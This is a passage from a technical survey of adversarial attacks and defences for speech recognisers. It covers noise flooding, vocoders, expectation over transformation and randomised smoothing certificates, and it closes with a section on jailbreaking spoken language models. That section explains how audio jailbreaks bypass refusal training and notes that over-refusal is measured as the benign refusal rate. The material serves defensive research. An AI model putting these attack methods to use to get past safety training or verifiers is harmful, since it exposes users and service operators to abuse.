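The noise adds a random term to the change in the loss that averages to zero, but it leaves the attacker's term unchanged. For example, a ten-second clip at 16 kHz might have a perturbation of 0.001 per sample and noise with σ = 0.01. If all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the perturbation changes the loss about 40 times as much as the noise typically does, although the noise is ten times as large. In a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, this noise is only 14 dB below the speech and clearly audible.

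Noise can therefore weaken an attack only if the loss is curved, so that the gradient at x + n points in a different direction from the gradient at x. This is plausible for an undefended recogniser, especially when an attack takes thousands of steps to fit a quiet perturbation to one exact sentence. The recogniser must also transcribe noisy speech accurately, which a model trained only on clean recordings may not do. Training it on noisy speech solves that problem but may make its gradient change less from one noise pattern to the next, which helps the attacker. The defence also depends on the attacker not having looked for a perturbation that works despite the noise.

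### Noise and a vocoder on two recognisers

In 2021, Żelasko and colleagues tested added noise as a defence for DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer recogniser built with the Espresso toolkit. Both were trained on 960 hours of LibriSpeech without added noise. The defence added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to the waveform. Noise with σ = 0.001 had little effect, and σ = 0.1 raised the WER of both systems to 70% or more even without an attack. Żelasko and colleagues also trained versions of both recognisers on speech with added noise whose σ varied randomly between 0 and 0.3.

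They compared adding noise with running the recording through a vocoder called WaveGAN. The vocoder reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, whose frequency bands are spaced as in human hearing, and generates a new waveform from the spectrogram.

The table gives WERs on 100 utterances, first for DeepSpeech 2 and then for the Transformer. PGD took seven steps and aimed at random phrases, but it almost never produced them, so it mainly spoiled the transcript. The targeted attack took many more steps and shaped the perturbation to be inaudible. A high WER against the attacker's phrase means the targeted attack failed to insert it.

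| Defence | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.001 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | Targeted, correct transcript | Targeted, attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% / 4.4% | 46.4% / 7.9% | 97.5% / 22.6% | 102.4% / 102.6% | 5.1% / 4.0% |
| Noise at test time | 20.9% / 11.9% | 31.3% / 11.7% | 90.6% / 33.3% | 98.8% / 103.0% | 80.1% / 24.7% |
| Noise in training | 13.2% / 5.6% | 30.1% / 6.1% | 87.5% / 18.1% | 97.2% / 99.7% | 82.6% / 12.6% |
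| Noise in both | 14.7% / 5.6% | 32.3% / 6.6% | 85.6% / 15.9% | 97.0% / 98.7% | 86.7% / 26.4% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% / 5.3% | 16.0% / 6.1% | 38.4% / 19.6% | 48.0% / 37.4% | 101.8% / 100.1% |
| Vocoder, noise in training | 17.0% / 5.2% | 31.4% / 6.2% | 32.1% / 7.4% | 37.2% / 15.8% | 102.4% / 101.7% |
| Same, attacker has the vocoder | 17.5% / – | 44.2% / – | 76.7% / – | 97.6% / – | 93.0% / – |

Test-time noise alone was a poor defence. It nearly doubled the WER of DeepSpeech 2 on clean speech and nearly tripled that of the Transformer. Both PGD attacks in the table also caused more errors on the Transformer with the noise than without it. Training on noise prevented most of this harm. After such training, test-time noise no longer harmed the Transformer on clean speech and lowered its WER slightly under the stronger PGD attack, from 18.1% to 15.9%. DeepSpeech 2 gained almost nothing from combining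 noise training with test-time noise.

Against the targeted attack, noise kept DeepSpeech 2 from producing the attacker's phrase but did not recover the speaker's words, since the WER against the correct transcript stayed near 100%. The Transformer still produced about three-quarters of the attacker's words. This doesn't show that Transformers benefit less from noise, because the attack on the Transformer started with a much higher perturbation limit (0.75 per sample, compared with 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2), and louder perturbations are harder to drown out.

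The vocoder did much better when the attacker did not account for it. An attacker who also had the vocoder's gradients pushed the WER under the targeted attack back up to 97.6%, though the transcript still did not contain the attacker's chosen phrase. Żelasko and colleagues ran this test only on DeepSpeech 2 because of the computation it required.

Żelasko and colleagues ran no comparable test for noise. They do not state whether the attacker knew that the system would add noise, and none of their attacks averages over several noise patterns. Their noise results are therefore best read as results against an attacker who did not account for the noise. Even so, they conclude that noise helps only to a limited extent, and mostly when it is added to the training data. Joshi's later experiments on a Conformer support this view, since test-time noise alone did not lower the WER under 500-step PGD.

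### Noise on the mel spectrogram

Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues (2022) propose mel-domain noise flooding in *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*. The system converts the recording into a mel spectrogram, adds Gaussian noise to it and uses a vocoder to generate a new waveform for the recogniser. The spectrogram discards detail that is not needed for speech, and the noise disturbs what remains of the perturbation.

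Mehlman and colleagues compared 100 clean recordings with their attacked versions and found most of the perturbation in the lower frequency bands, so they added more noise there. Because the vocoder's output contains audible artefacts, they also fine-tuned the recogniser, DeepSpeech 2, on a mixture of 70% resynthesised and 30% original speech, all with added noise.

The baseline defence added noise to the waveform at 15 dB below the speech and averaged the recogniser's character probabilities over five noisy copies. The next table gives WERs against the correct transcript. The PGD attacks were untargeted, took 100 steps and were run on 500 recordings. A perturbation with a Euclidean size of 1.5 changes each sample by about 0.004 if the attacker spreads it evenly over a ten-second clip. The last column covers Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack, which was run on about half as many recordings.

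| Defence | Clean | PGD, Euclidean size 0.5 | PGD, Euclidean size 1.5 | PGD, 0.005 per sample | PGD, 0.01 per sample | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% | 96.3% | 115.4% | 106.3% |
| Waveform noise | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% | 49.2% | 93.3% | 43.8% |
| MelGAN vocoder | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% | 89.9% | 104.0% | 93.8% |
| MelGAN vocoder with mel noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% | 47.1% | 65.6% | 56.3% |

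The MelGAN vocoder gave little protection by itself, so most of the protection came from the noise. Mel noise was clearly better than waveform noise against loud PGD perturbations, about equal against quiet ones and worse against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Part of mel noise's advantage may come from the fine-tuning, which the paper does not mention for the baseline. The targeted attack failed against both kinds of noise, but it was already weak on the undefended recogniser, where the WER against its chosen phrase was 67%.

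Mel noise made almost no difference with a second vocoder, the WaveGAN. Under the Euclidean attack of size 1.5, the WER was 39.2% without the noise and 40.5% with it. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that this vocoder already behaves randomly because it takes a random vector as a second input, which changes the attacker's gradient at every step. If so, part of its apparent strength may come from randomness in the gradient, which an attacker can average out. They report no test of the WaveGAN against an attack that does this.

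The best distribution of noise across the frequency bands also depended on the attack. Under the Euclidean attack of size 1.5, putting more noise in the low bands gave a WER of 52.4%, compared with 64.0% for equal noise in every band. Under PGD with 0.01 per sample, the uneven noise gave 65.6%, compared with 25.8% for equal noise. Adjusting the noise to one attack can therefore more than double the errors under another, and an attacker who knows the distribution could concentrate the perturbation where the noise is weakest.

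The attacks in the table did not average over noise patterns. In a further test, an attacker who knew of the noise averaged the gradient over five runs of the system at each step. This raised the WER under the Euclidean attack of size 1.5 from 52.4% to 63.3%. With the vocoder alone the WER was 84.2%, so adding noise lowered it by 32 points when the attacker did not average and by 21 points when the attacker did. Mehlman and colleagues still call this a fairly strong defence, but five runs are few, and the paper gives no result for more runs or for a targeted attack with averaging.

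### Training on noise alone

If noise in training helps more than noise at test time, a developer might train on noisy speech without adding noise to the incoming audio. An ordinary white-box attack then tests the whole defence, as it does with adversarial training.

Pizzi and colleagues found in 2024 that targeted attacks still succeeded at least 74% of the time after such training. They also measured how well the trained models handled ordinary noise. The model on which the attack success rate fell to 74% cut its WER on noisy speech from 19.5% to 11.5%. A second attention-based model cut its WER from 21.1% to 14.4%, but the attack success rate on it fell only from 98.3% to 96.0%. The transformer barely improved on noisy speech and remained fully open to attack. Resistance to noise is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to attack, and a model's WER on clean speech had no clear connection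 with its resistance to attack. Pizzi and colleagues suspect that the gains may come from having more, and more varied, training data.

Speech denoisers are a harder test of the same idea because they are built to remove noise. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, attacked four public denoisers of the kind used in video calls. White-box PGD could make all four turn intelligible speech into gibberish, even when the recording contained almost no noise. The perturbations stayed 12 dB below the level at which a model of human hearing predicts people would notice them. In a study with 15 audio and multimedia researchers, listeners comparing attacked and clean clips were right 59% of the time, not significantly better than guessing. FullSubNet+ was harder to attack than the other denoisers, but only because its gradients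 exploded.

Schwarzer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the attacked audio before denoising. The noise restored some intelligibility, but only at levels that also worsened the denoisers' performance on unattacked speech. The attacker did not know about the noise, and Schwarzer and colleagues expect that an attacker who did could find perturbations that survive it.

### Averaging over the noise

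Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the usual way to find such perturbations. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) to make objects that an image classifier mislabels from any angle. They treated the viewpoint, lighting and camera noise as random transformations and optimised the average result. In one experiment, they altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. The classifier gave the attacker's label in 96.4% of the tests.

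Against a recogniser that adds noise, an untargeted EOT attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximises the average loss

E_n [ L(f(x + δ + n), y) ]

where E_n is the average over all noise patterns. As Athalye and colleagues note in their study of obfuscated gradients, the gradient of this average equals the average of the gradients. The attacker can therefore estimate it by drawing m noise patterns himself:

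ĝ = (1/m) · [ ∇L(f(x + δ + n₁), y) + … + ∇L(f(x + δ + n_m), y) ]

The attacker then takes an ordinary PGD step with ĝ and draws new noise for the next step. For a targeted attack, he lowers the loss for the target phrase t in the same way. If a transformation in the defence is not differentiable, he can combine EOT with BPDA.

With independent draws, the sampling error of ĝ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so 64 draws cut it eightfold. Suppose the true average gradient for one audio sample is 0.1, and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.8 around it. One draw then gives the right sign 55% of the time. With 64 draws, the standard deviation of their average falls to 0.1 and the sign is right 84% of the time. If the same holds for all samples and their gradients are equally large, a PGD step based on one draw has 10% of the effect of a step with the exact gradient, and a step based on 64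 draws has 68%. Using 64 draws requires 64 times as many forward and backward passes as using one.

Attackers often use fewer draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020), a study of image defences, puts the usual number at about 10 to 30. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) used 10 and found no significant gain from more. The number needed depends on how much the gradient varies between draws, so a tester should increase m until the attack stops improving.

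An attacker does not always need explicit averaging. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated attacks on five random image defences that earlier researchers had broken with EOT, but used only one draw per step. With enough small steps, PGD still succeeded on 96% to 100% of the images. Each step uses fresh noise, so the errors of different steps partly cancel. EOT became useful when the defence added a lot of noise. With the same number of gradient calculations against an image classifier behind strong Gaussian noise, the targeted success rate was 40.3% for 100 steps with ten draws each and 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each.

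### Why secret noise is a weak secret

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a standard rule in computer security, a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows everything about it except a small secret such as a key. Adding fresh noise to each input seems to fit this rule. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts random values drawn for each input as a legitimate secret, provided the attacker is assumed to know their distribution.

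However, an attacker can learn more by sampling random noise than by guessing encryption keys. Decryption with a key that is wrong in a single bit yields nonsense, so trying other keys reveals nothing useful. A recogniser must transcribe clean speech correctly whatever noise it draws, so it must respond similarly to nearly all noise patterns. The attacker's own draws are therefore a good guide to the defender's, and he can look for a perturbation that works for most patterns without knowing which one the system will use.

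Gao and colleagues describe this as a conflict between a defence's robustness and the model's invariance, meaning how little the model's answers depend on the random change. They prove it for a simple case in which the input is one number, with a mean of −1 for one class and +1 for the other and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier goes by the sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1, which shifts the inputs as well as scattering them, and retraining moves the classifier's threshold to match. For noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a perturbation budget of 0.5, their formulas give these results:

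| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, old threshold | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained threshold | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

With the noise, the classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack than it would with no defence. The noise looks helpful because Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share in the last column, but it raises this share only by causing mistakes on inputs an attacker could easily have changed anyway. Once retraining and voting have restored the classifier's accuracy, the extra robustness is gone.

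In their experiments on photographs, fine-tuning a classifier to tolerate the noise also made attacks considerably more successful. The speech results are mixed. With noise at test time, training on noise lowered the WER of Żelasko's Transformer from 11.9% to 5.6% on clean speech and from 33.3% to 15.9% under the stronger PGD attack. DeepSpeech 2 also became more accurate on clean speech, but the increase in WER caused by the weaker PGD attack grew from about 10 points to 18. The speech attacks took only seven steps and did not average over the noise, so they may have missed perturbations that a stronger attack would find.

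The randomness itself may contribute little. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the noise patterns in an image classifier that votes over noisy copies, in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. With five or more copies, PGD did about as well against the fixed version as against the random one, so the protection came from combining several answers. Fixing the noise mattered more for a defence that adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model. Its accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise.

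Fresh noise also gives an attacker more chances. If the system answers correctly with probability p each time, it answers correctly N times in a row with probability p^N. Suppose a speaker verifier with random noise rejects an impostor's recording 95% of the time. An impostor who submits the same file 20 times has a 64% chance of getting in. With fixed noise, resubmitting would not help because the verifier would give the same answer every time. Locking the account after three failures would reduce the impostor's chance to 14%, but a transcription service has no comparable reason to refuse a file that a customer uploads again.

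### What randomness still costs the attacker

A perturbation generally has to be larger to work for most noise patterns than to work for a single input. In the 2017 experiments with photographs and printed objects, a wider range of transformations also tended to require a larger perturbation.

How much larger the perturbation must be depends again on the curvature of the loss. Suppose a perturbation just reaches the point where the recogniser makes a mistake, so that with random noise added the attack works half the time. If the loss is linear and all entries of the gradient have the same magnitude, the attacker can raise the success rate to 95% by increasing every sample's change by 1.645 · σ/√N. For σ = 0.01 and a ten-second clip, that is 0.00004, or 4% of a budget of 0.001. The increase is substantial only if the noise also changes the direction of the gradient. Mehlman's results suggest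 that it does in a real recogniser, since averaging over five runs recovered only about a third of what the attacker had lost to the noise.

Averaging also doesn't give the attacker the best perturbation for the noise the system actually draws. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), which studies image defences that add and remove noise, compares EOT to a transfer attack because the attacker optimises for one set of random draws and faces another. In its experiments, the averaged gradient matched the true gradient only slightly better than a gradient from a different random draw. A system with much randomness can therefore keep some accuracy under EOT, but may lose it if the attacker can predict the random numbers, for example by guessing the software's seed.

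A 100-step attack with 64 draws of noise per step needs 6,400 forward and backward passes per recording instead of 100. An attacker with a copy of the model and a few graphics cards can usually run this many, and can process the draws in parallel. An attacker without the model has to estimate gradients from a service's noisy answers, and each query costs money or attracts attention. According to Gao and colleagues, random changes still hinder attackers who have few queries and limited knowledge of the defence. Even these attackers may be able to work out the type of noise from the answers and then continue on their own computers, unless the defender keeps changing the type.

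## Randomised smoothing and guarantees for speech

Like an attacker, a defender can average over random noise. In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. With enough copies, the answer hardly depends on the particular noise, so the defence does not rely on keeping the noise secret. If a large majority of the copies give the same answer, there is also a mathematical proof that no sufficiently small change to the recording can alter that answer, whatever attack produces the change.

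### The theorem

Let f be a classifier, and let g(x) be the label that f gives most often when each sample of x receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the following. If f gives this label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g(x + δ) is the same label for every change δ with

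‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a standard normal variable falls below 1.28 with probability 0.9. The right-hand side is the certified radius. The theorem holds for any f, including a neural network of any size or design.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy recordings, one centred on x and the other on x + δ. They differ only along the direction of δ, where each is a bell curve of width σ and their centres are ‖δ‖₂ apart. Suppose f gives the right label to 90% of the first cloud. The worst case for the defender is that the other 10% all lie at the far end in the direction of δ, because the attack moves the cloud that way. The boundary is then a flat plane at a distance of 1.28σ from x. After the attack, the share of right labels is

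Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

With a flat boundary, σ = 0.01 and a change of size 0.005, the right label gets 78% of the vote and still wins. At a size of 0.0128, its share falls to 50% and another label can win. Any other arrangement of the mistakes would give the right label at least as large a share. Since a flat boundary is possible, no proof that uses only p can give a larger radius.

Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing does not change a classifier with a flat boundary, so it adds no robustness, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. A deep network has a more irregular boundary, and the vote over noisy copies of a recording can outweigh wrong answers in small regions near the original.

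### Estimating the majority

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the certification program estimates it. In Cohen's experiments, the program first classified 100 noisy copies of the input to find the most common label. It then classified 100,000 new copies, counted how often that label appeared, and calculated a lower bound for p that holds with 99.9% confidence. It abstained if the bound was not above one half. If 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.89, and with σ = 0.01 the radius is 0.0123 instead of the 0.0128 that p = 0.9 would give.

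The number of copies also limits the radius. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), which gives these maximum radii:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Lower bound for p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |

To certify one ten-second clip with 100,000 copies, the model has to process about 278 hours of audio. If the system only has to predict a label, not certify it, it can use far fewer copies, but it must abstain when the vote is close. With 100 copies, Cohen's classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, abstained on 12% of unattacked images. An attacker can exploit this by making a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system will then often abstain, although it will rarely give a wrong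 label.

The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes the ideal radius from the one a program computes, which rounding errors can make too large.

### What the radius means for a recording

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.0128. Changing every sample of a ten-second clip by 0.001 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean size of 0.4, about 31 times the certified radius. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers only 0.000032 per sample, or about one step of 16-bit audio. In a recording with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, that change is 64 dB below the speech. Most speech experiments use louder attacks, 25 to 40 dB below the speech.

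The guarantee covers larger changes if they are brief. An attacker could change each sample by 0.001 for a hundredth of a second and stay within the radius. The guarantee doesn't cover numerically large changes, even if they sound harmless, such as a slight delay or a sentence resynthesised by a vocoder.

More noise gives a larger radius, but the model has to recognise speech through that noise. To cover the change of size 0.4 with p = 0.9, σ would have to be 0.31, six times the level of speech at 0.05. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, σ would have to be 0.105, twice the level of the speech. In Żelasko's tests, σ = 0.1 was already far too much for recognisers that had not trained on noise.

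Cohen and colleagues found the same trade-off with photographs. Their smoothed ImageNet classifiers were 67% accurate with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49%, meaning that 49% of images got the right label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a radius of 3, the highest certified accuracy was 12%, with σ = 1. They trained each classifier on images with the same amount of noise as they used in the vote.

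### Why transcripts are hard to vote on

A keyword spotter chooses among a few labels, so one of them can easily win more than half the votes, but a recogniser can output any sentence. If each word of a 20-word sentence is transcribed correctly in 95% of the noisy copies, and the errors are independent, only 36% of the copies produce the whole sentence correctly. Olivier and Raj found that 100 copies with noise 15 dB below the speech typically gave 100 different transcripts, in which case a majority vote over whole sentences has no winner.

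They therefore voted on individual words with ROVER, a program that NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognisers. ROVER takes one transcript as a base and aligns the others with it one at a time, using word timings and minimising insertions, deletions and substitutions. It then chooses the most frequent word at each position. If three noisy copies are transcribed as "turn the light off", "turn a lights off" and "burn the lights off", the vote gives "turn the lights off", which matches none of the three transcripts.

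Olivier and Raj also tried averaging the recogniser's scores for each character before decoding. Unlike a word vote, which counts every copy equally, averaging gives more influence to copies with very confident scores, and an attacker can make wrong answers very confident.

The table compares these methods on clean LibriSpeech recordings with added noise. Without noise, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 9.7% and the Transformer 5.7%.

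| Recogniser and method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech2, one noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on sentences, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Averaged character scores, 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Speech enhancement, one copy | 17% | 33% |
| Training on noise, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Training on noise, ROVER with 16 copies | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, one noisy copy | 12% | 35% |
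| Transformer, enhancement and ROVER with 16 copies | 8.1% | 15% |

Training on noise helped most. Olivier and Raj fine-tuned a DeepSpeech2 model, originally trained on clean speech, for one pass over the data with the same noise level as in the vote. With ROVER, the fine-tuned model was about as accurate at σ = 0.01 as the original was without noise. Developers who cannot retrain their recogniser can use the enhancement step, a filter from 1996 that estimates how much of the signal is noise and suppresses it. This step added nothing to a model already trained on noise. Using more than 16 copies barely improved ROVER's results, and its running time grew so quickly that more than 50 were impractical.

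### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj tested the system with adaptive attacks that combined EOT, with 16 noise patterns per step, and BPDA, with the identity function in place of the enhancement filter. PGD was untargeted and took 50 steps. The last column gives the speech-to-perturbation ratio at which Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack largely succeeded, so a lower figure means a louder perturbation. All results are for DeepSpeech2 on 100 recordings, with σ = 0.01 except in the last row.

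| Defence | Clean | PGD, 35 dB | PGD, 25 dB | PGD, 15 dB | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Training on noise only | 12% | 50% | 82% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Training on noise, one noisy copy | 11% | 30% | 57% | 100% | 14 dB |
| Training on noise, ROVER | 9% | 31% | 59% | 100% | 14 dB |
| Enhancement, ROVER | 20% | 34% | 60% | 92% | 10 dB |
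| Training on noise, ROVER, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 60% | 100% | 8 dB |

Test-time noise cut the WER under the weakest PGD attack from 50% to 30% in a model trained with noise. Żelasko and colleagues had found almost no such gain on the same architecture. Voting made hardly any difference under attack. It improved transcripts of clean speech, which lets a developer use more noise, but doubling the noise to σ = 0.02 did not help much against PGD either.

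The defence worked better against targeted attacks. With training on noise and ROVER, the attacker needed a perturbation about 4.5 times as large at σ = 0.01 as with no defence, and about nine times as large at σ = 0.02. That last perturbation was 8 dB below the speech, where a listener would clearly hear it.

Olivier and Raj claim in their abstract robustness to all attacks that use inaudible noise. They consider perturbations hard to hear when they are more than 20 to 25 dB below the speech. At 25 dB, PGD still made the defended recognisers get about 60% of words wrong, and at 35 dB it more than tripled the WER of the most accurate one. The claim is therefore reasonable for targeted attacks but not for attacks meant only to spoil the transcript.

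### What Olivier and Raj proved

The error rates above are measurements, and a stronger attack could raise them. Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for transcripts by turning the recogniser into a classifier with two labels. They choose a reference sentence s and a limit k, and label each noisy copy by whether its transcript differs from s by a WER of less than k. If the WER is below k with probability at least p, and p is above one half, Cohen's theorem guarantees that more than half of the noisy transcripts will still be within k of s after any change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

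They did not use this result to compute certificates, because that would have taken tens of thousands of recogniser runs per sentence. The certified radius would also have been far too small to cover the attacks they tested. In a ten-second clip at a level of 0.05, a perturbation 35 dB below the speech has a Euclidean size of 0.36, 28 times the radius for σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9.

The proof covers the individual noisy transcripts but not the sentence ROVER assembles from them. The guarantee would extend to the final output if the system combined the transcripts differently. Suppose it returned a sentence u within k word changes of more than half the noisy transcripts. After a small attack, more than half are also within k word changes of the sentence s. At least one transcript must be in both majorities, so u and s differ by at most 2k word changes. Olivier and Raj mention a related method,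 center smoothing, which Kumar and Goldstein proposed for outputs other than labels, but leave open whether it would give a tighter bound.

Guaranteeing a limit on the number of wrong words is also weak protection for commands. With k = 10%, a 20-word instruction could have one wrong word, and "on" instead of "off" would be enough to do harm. The reference sentence may also be wrong, since the proof only shows that the output stays close to it.

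A tester who has the correct transcripts can use the same mathematics to bound the average WER. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing certifies the average of any bounded function, and the WER is bounded if the tester caps it at 100%. Suppose the capped WER averages 5% over the noise, with σ = 0.01. After any change of size 0.005, the average is at most

Φ( Φ⁻¹(0.05) + 0.005 / 0.01 ) = 13%

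At a size of 0.0128, the limit rises to 36%.

### Certified speaker identification

Speaker identification is easier to certify because the output is one of the enrolled speakers. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which deals with speaker recognition, used smoothing as a practical defence, with a classifier fine-tuned on noisy audio. It found that smoothing also worked well against attacks that limit the change to each audio sample, although the certificate covers only changes limited by their total Euclidean size.

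Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) computed robustness certificates for speaker recognition models in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations*. They know of no earlier proofs for such models, but *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) had already used smoothing to certify a network that classifies speakers by gender.

Their method averages embeddings instead of counting votes. Let g(x) be the average embedding of the noisy copies, c₁ the stored vector of the closest enrolled speaker and c₂ that of the second closest. All stored vectors and individual embeddings have length 1. The method calculates

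φ = ½ + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2 · ‖c₁ − c₂‖)

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. φ lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds one half as long as c₁ is closer than c₂, so it plays the role of p. The certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(φ).

The geometry keeps this radius small. Even if the average embedding matches c₁ perfectly and c₂ is at a right angle to it, φ is only 0.854 and the radius is 1.05σ, whereas a vote over labels could reach 3.81σ with 100,000 copies. Korzh and colleagues report that ordinary smoothing also gave larger radii in their tests. But their method works with embeddings and needs no class probabilities, so it suits systems that enrol new speakers after training.

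The tests used three-second recordings from VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech, with 1,118 enrolled speakers, σ = 0.01 and up to 100,000 noisy copies. Without smoothing, the two models identified 95.0% and 88.3% of recordings correctly. Certification took about 120 seconds for the first model and 30 for the second. Korzh and colleagues plot certified accuracy only for very small radii, mostly up to about 0.004. A change of 0.004 spread evenly over three seconds alters each sample by 0.6 of a 16-bit step. Longer recordings gave better results up to a point. Accuracy under PGD and other attacks stayed well above the certified accuracy, but a stronger attack might bring it closer.

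The default settings also weaken the proof. The method needs a correct confidence interval for the distance to every enrolled speaker, and each interval may fail with probability 0.001. By the paper's own formula, the chance of an error somewhere can be as high as

1 − 0.999^1119 = 67%

The true chance is probably much lower, because the intervals are conservative. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million per interval would lower the limit to 0.11%, and changing this probability had little effect on certified accuracy in the experiments.

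Each certificate applies to one recording, so a new recording of the same person needs its own certificate. The certificate does not cover deepfakes, because they are not small changes to an existing recording. It also does not apply directly to speaker verification, because the method needs the two closest enrolled speakers.

### Certified keyword spotting

In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certified a small network that sorts one-second recordings into 12 classes of spoken command. The network had trained on noisy speech, and each certificate used 10,000 noisy copies of the recording. Park and colleagues scaled every recording to a root-mean-square level of 1, so their σ gives the noise level relative to the speech.

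| σ | Correct, with a radius above zero | Median radius | Median radius, dB below speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 92.25% | 0.0080 | 84 |
| 0.005 | 92.55% | 0.0160 | 78 |
| 0.01 | 92.65% | 0.0320 | 72 |
| 0.02 | 92.10% | 0.0640 | 66 |

The accuracy is high, but the radii are tiny. In a recording at a level of 0.05, the largest median radius covers a change of 0.8 of a 16-bit step per sample when the change is spread evenly.

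Every median radius in the table equals 3.2σ, the largest that 10,000 noisy copies can certify. For a typical recording, all the copies therefore got the same label, and the noise level and number of copies, rather than the network, limited the radius. The strongest noise was still 34 dB below the speech and hardly reduced accuracy, so there is room to add more noise. A short recording also helps, because the same change per sample has a smaller Euclidean size when there are fewer samples. Covering a change of 0.001 per sample in a one-second clip at a level of 0.05 would require a σ of about 0.04, which puts the noise 2 dB below the speech. The network would still have to label nearly all the noisy copies with the right keyword, and the experiment did not test noise anywhere near that level.

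Park and colleagues mainly warn that certificates for audio are often not comparable, because each guarantee covers changes to the representation that receives the noise. If a developer adds noise to the mel spectrogram, the certificate covers changes to the spectrogram, and its radius cannot easily be converted into a limit on changes to the waveform. In a test on environmental sounds with σ = 0.02, smoothing the spectrogram certified 68.42% of recordings and smoothing the waveform certified 65.53%, but the higher figure does not show better protection against someone who alters the audio file.

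Processing the audio after adding noise causes another problem. When Park and colleagues clipped the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1, the share of certified keywords at σ = 0.0025 fell from 92.25% to 80.05%. With clipping, the change to the waveform was about 270 times as large as the noise alone. Clipping probably removed part of the speech itself, because speech scaled to a root-mean-square level of 1 has many peaks above 1. The theorem still holds, but it certifies the classifier and the clipping step together, so the certificate is valid only for a system that clips its input in the same way.

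## The defences in spoken language models

A spoken language model answers a recording instead of transcribing it, and its developers train it to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is an attack that gets a harmful answer despite this training.

### From a wrong transcript to a harmful answer

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser succeeds only if the output matches one chosen phrase. A jailbreak succeeds with any answer that gives the harmful help, whatever its wording. If H is the set of all such answers, the probability that the model gives one of them in response to a recording x is

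P(H | x) = Σ P(t | x), summed over all t in H

An attacker only has to make one harmful answer likely, so the defender has to keep the total probability of all harmful answers low. A defence that makes one harmful answer less likely may leave many others unaffected.

The perturbation budget also matters much less here, because the attacker usually sends the recording himself and doesn't need it to sound innocent to anyone else. He can use a loud perturbation if the model still understands the request, or record a different sentence altogether. Quiet perturbations matter mainly when the audio has to reach someone else's assistant unnoticed, for example through a video playing in the same room.

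Evaluation also becomes harder, because a model that refuses every request is safe but useless. A test must therefore measure how often attacks succeed, how well the model answers ordinary questions, and how often it refuses harmless requests (the benign refusal rate). Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers, so their results also depend on how well that judge works.

### The noise defence in SpeechGuard

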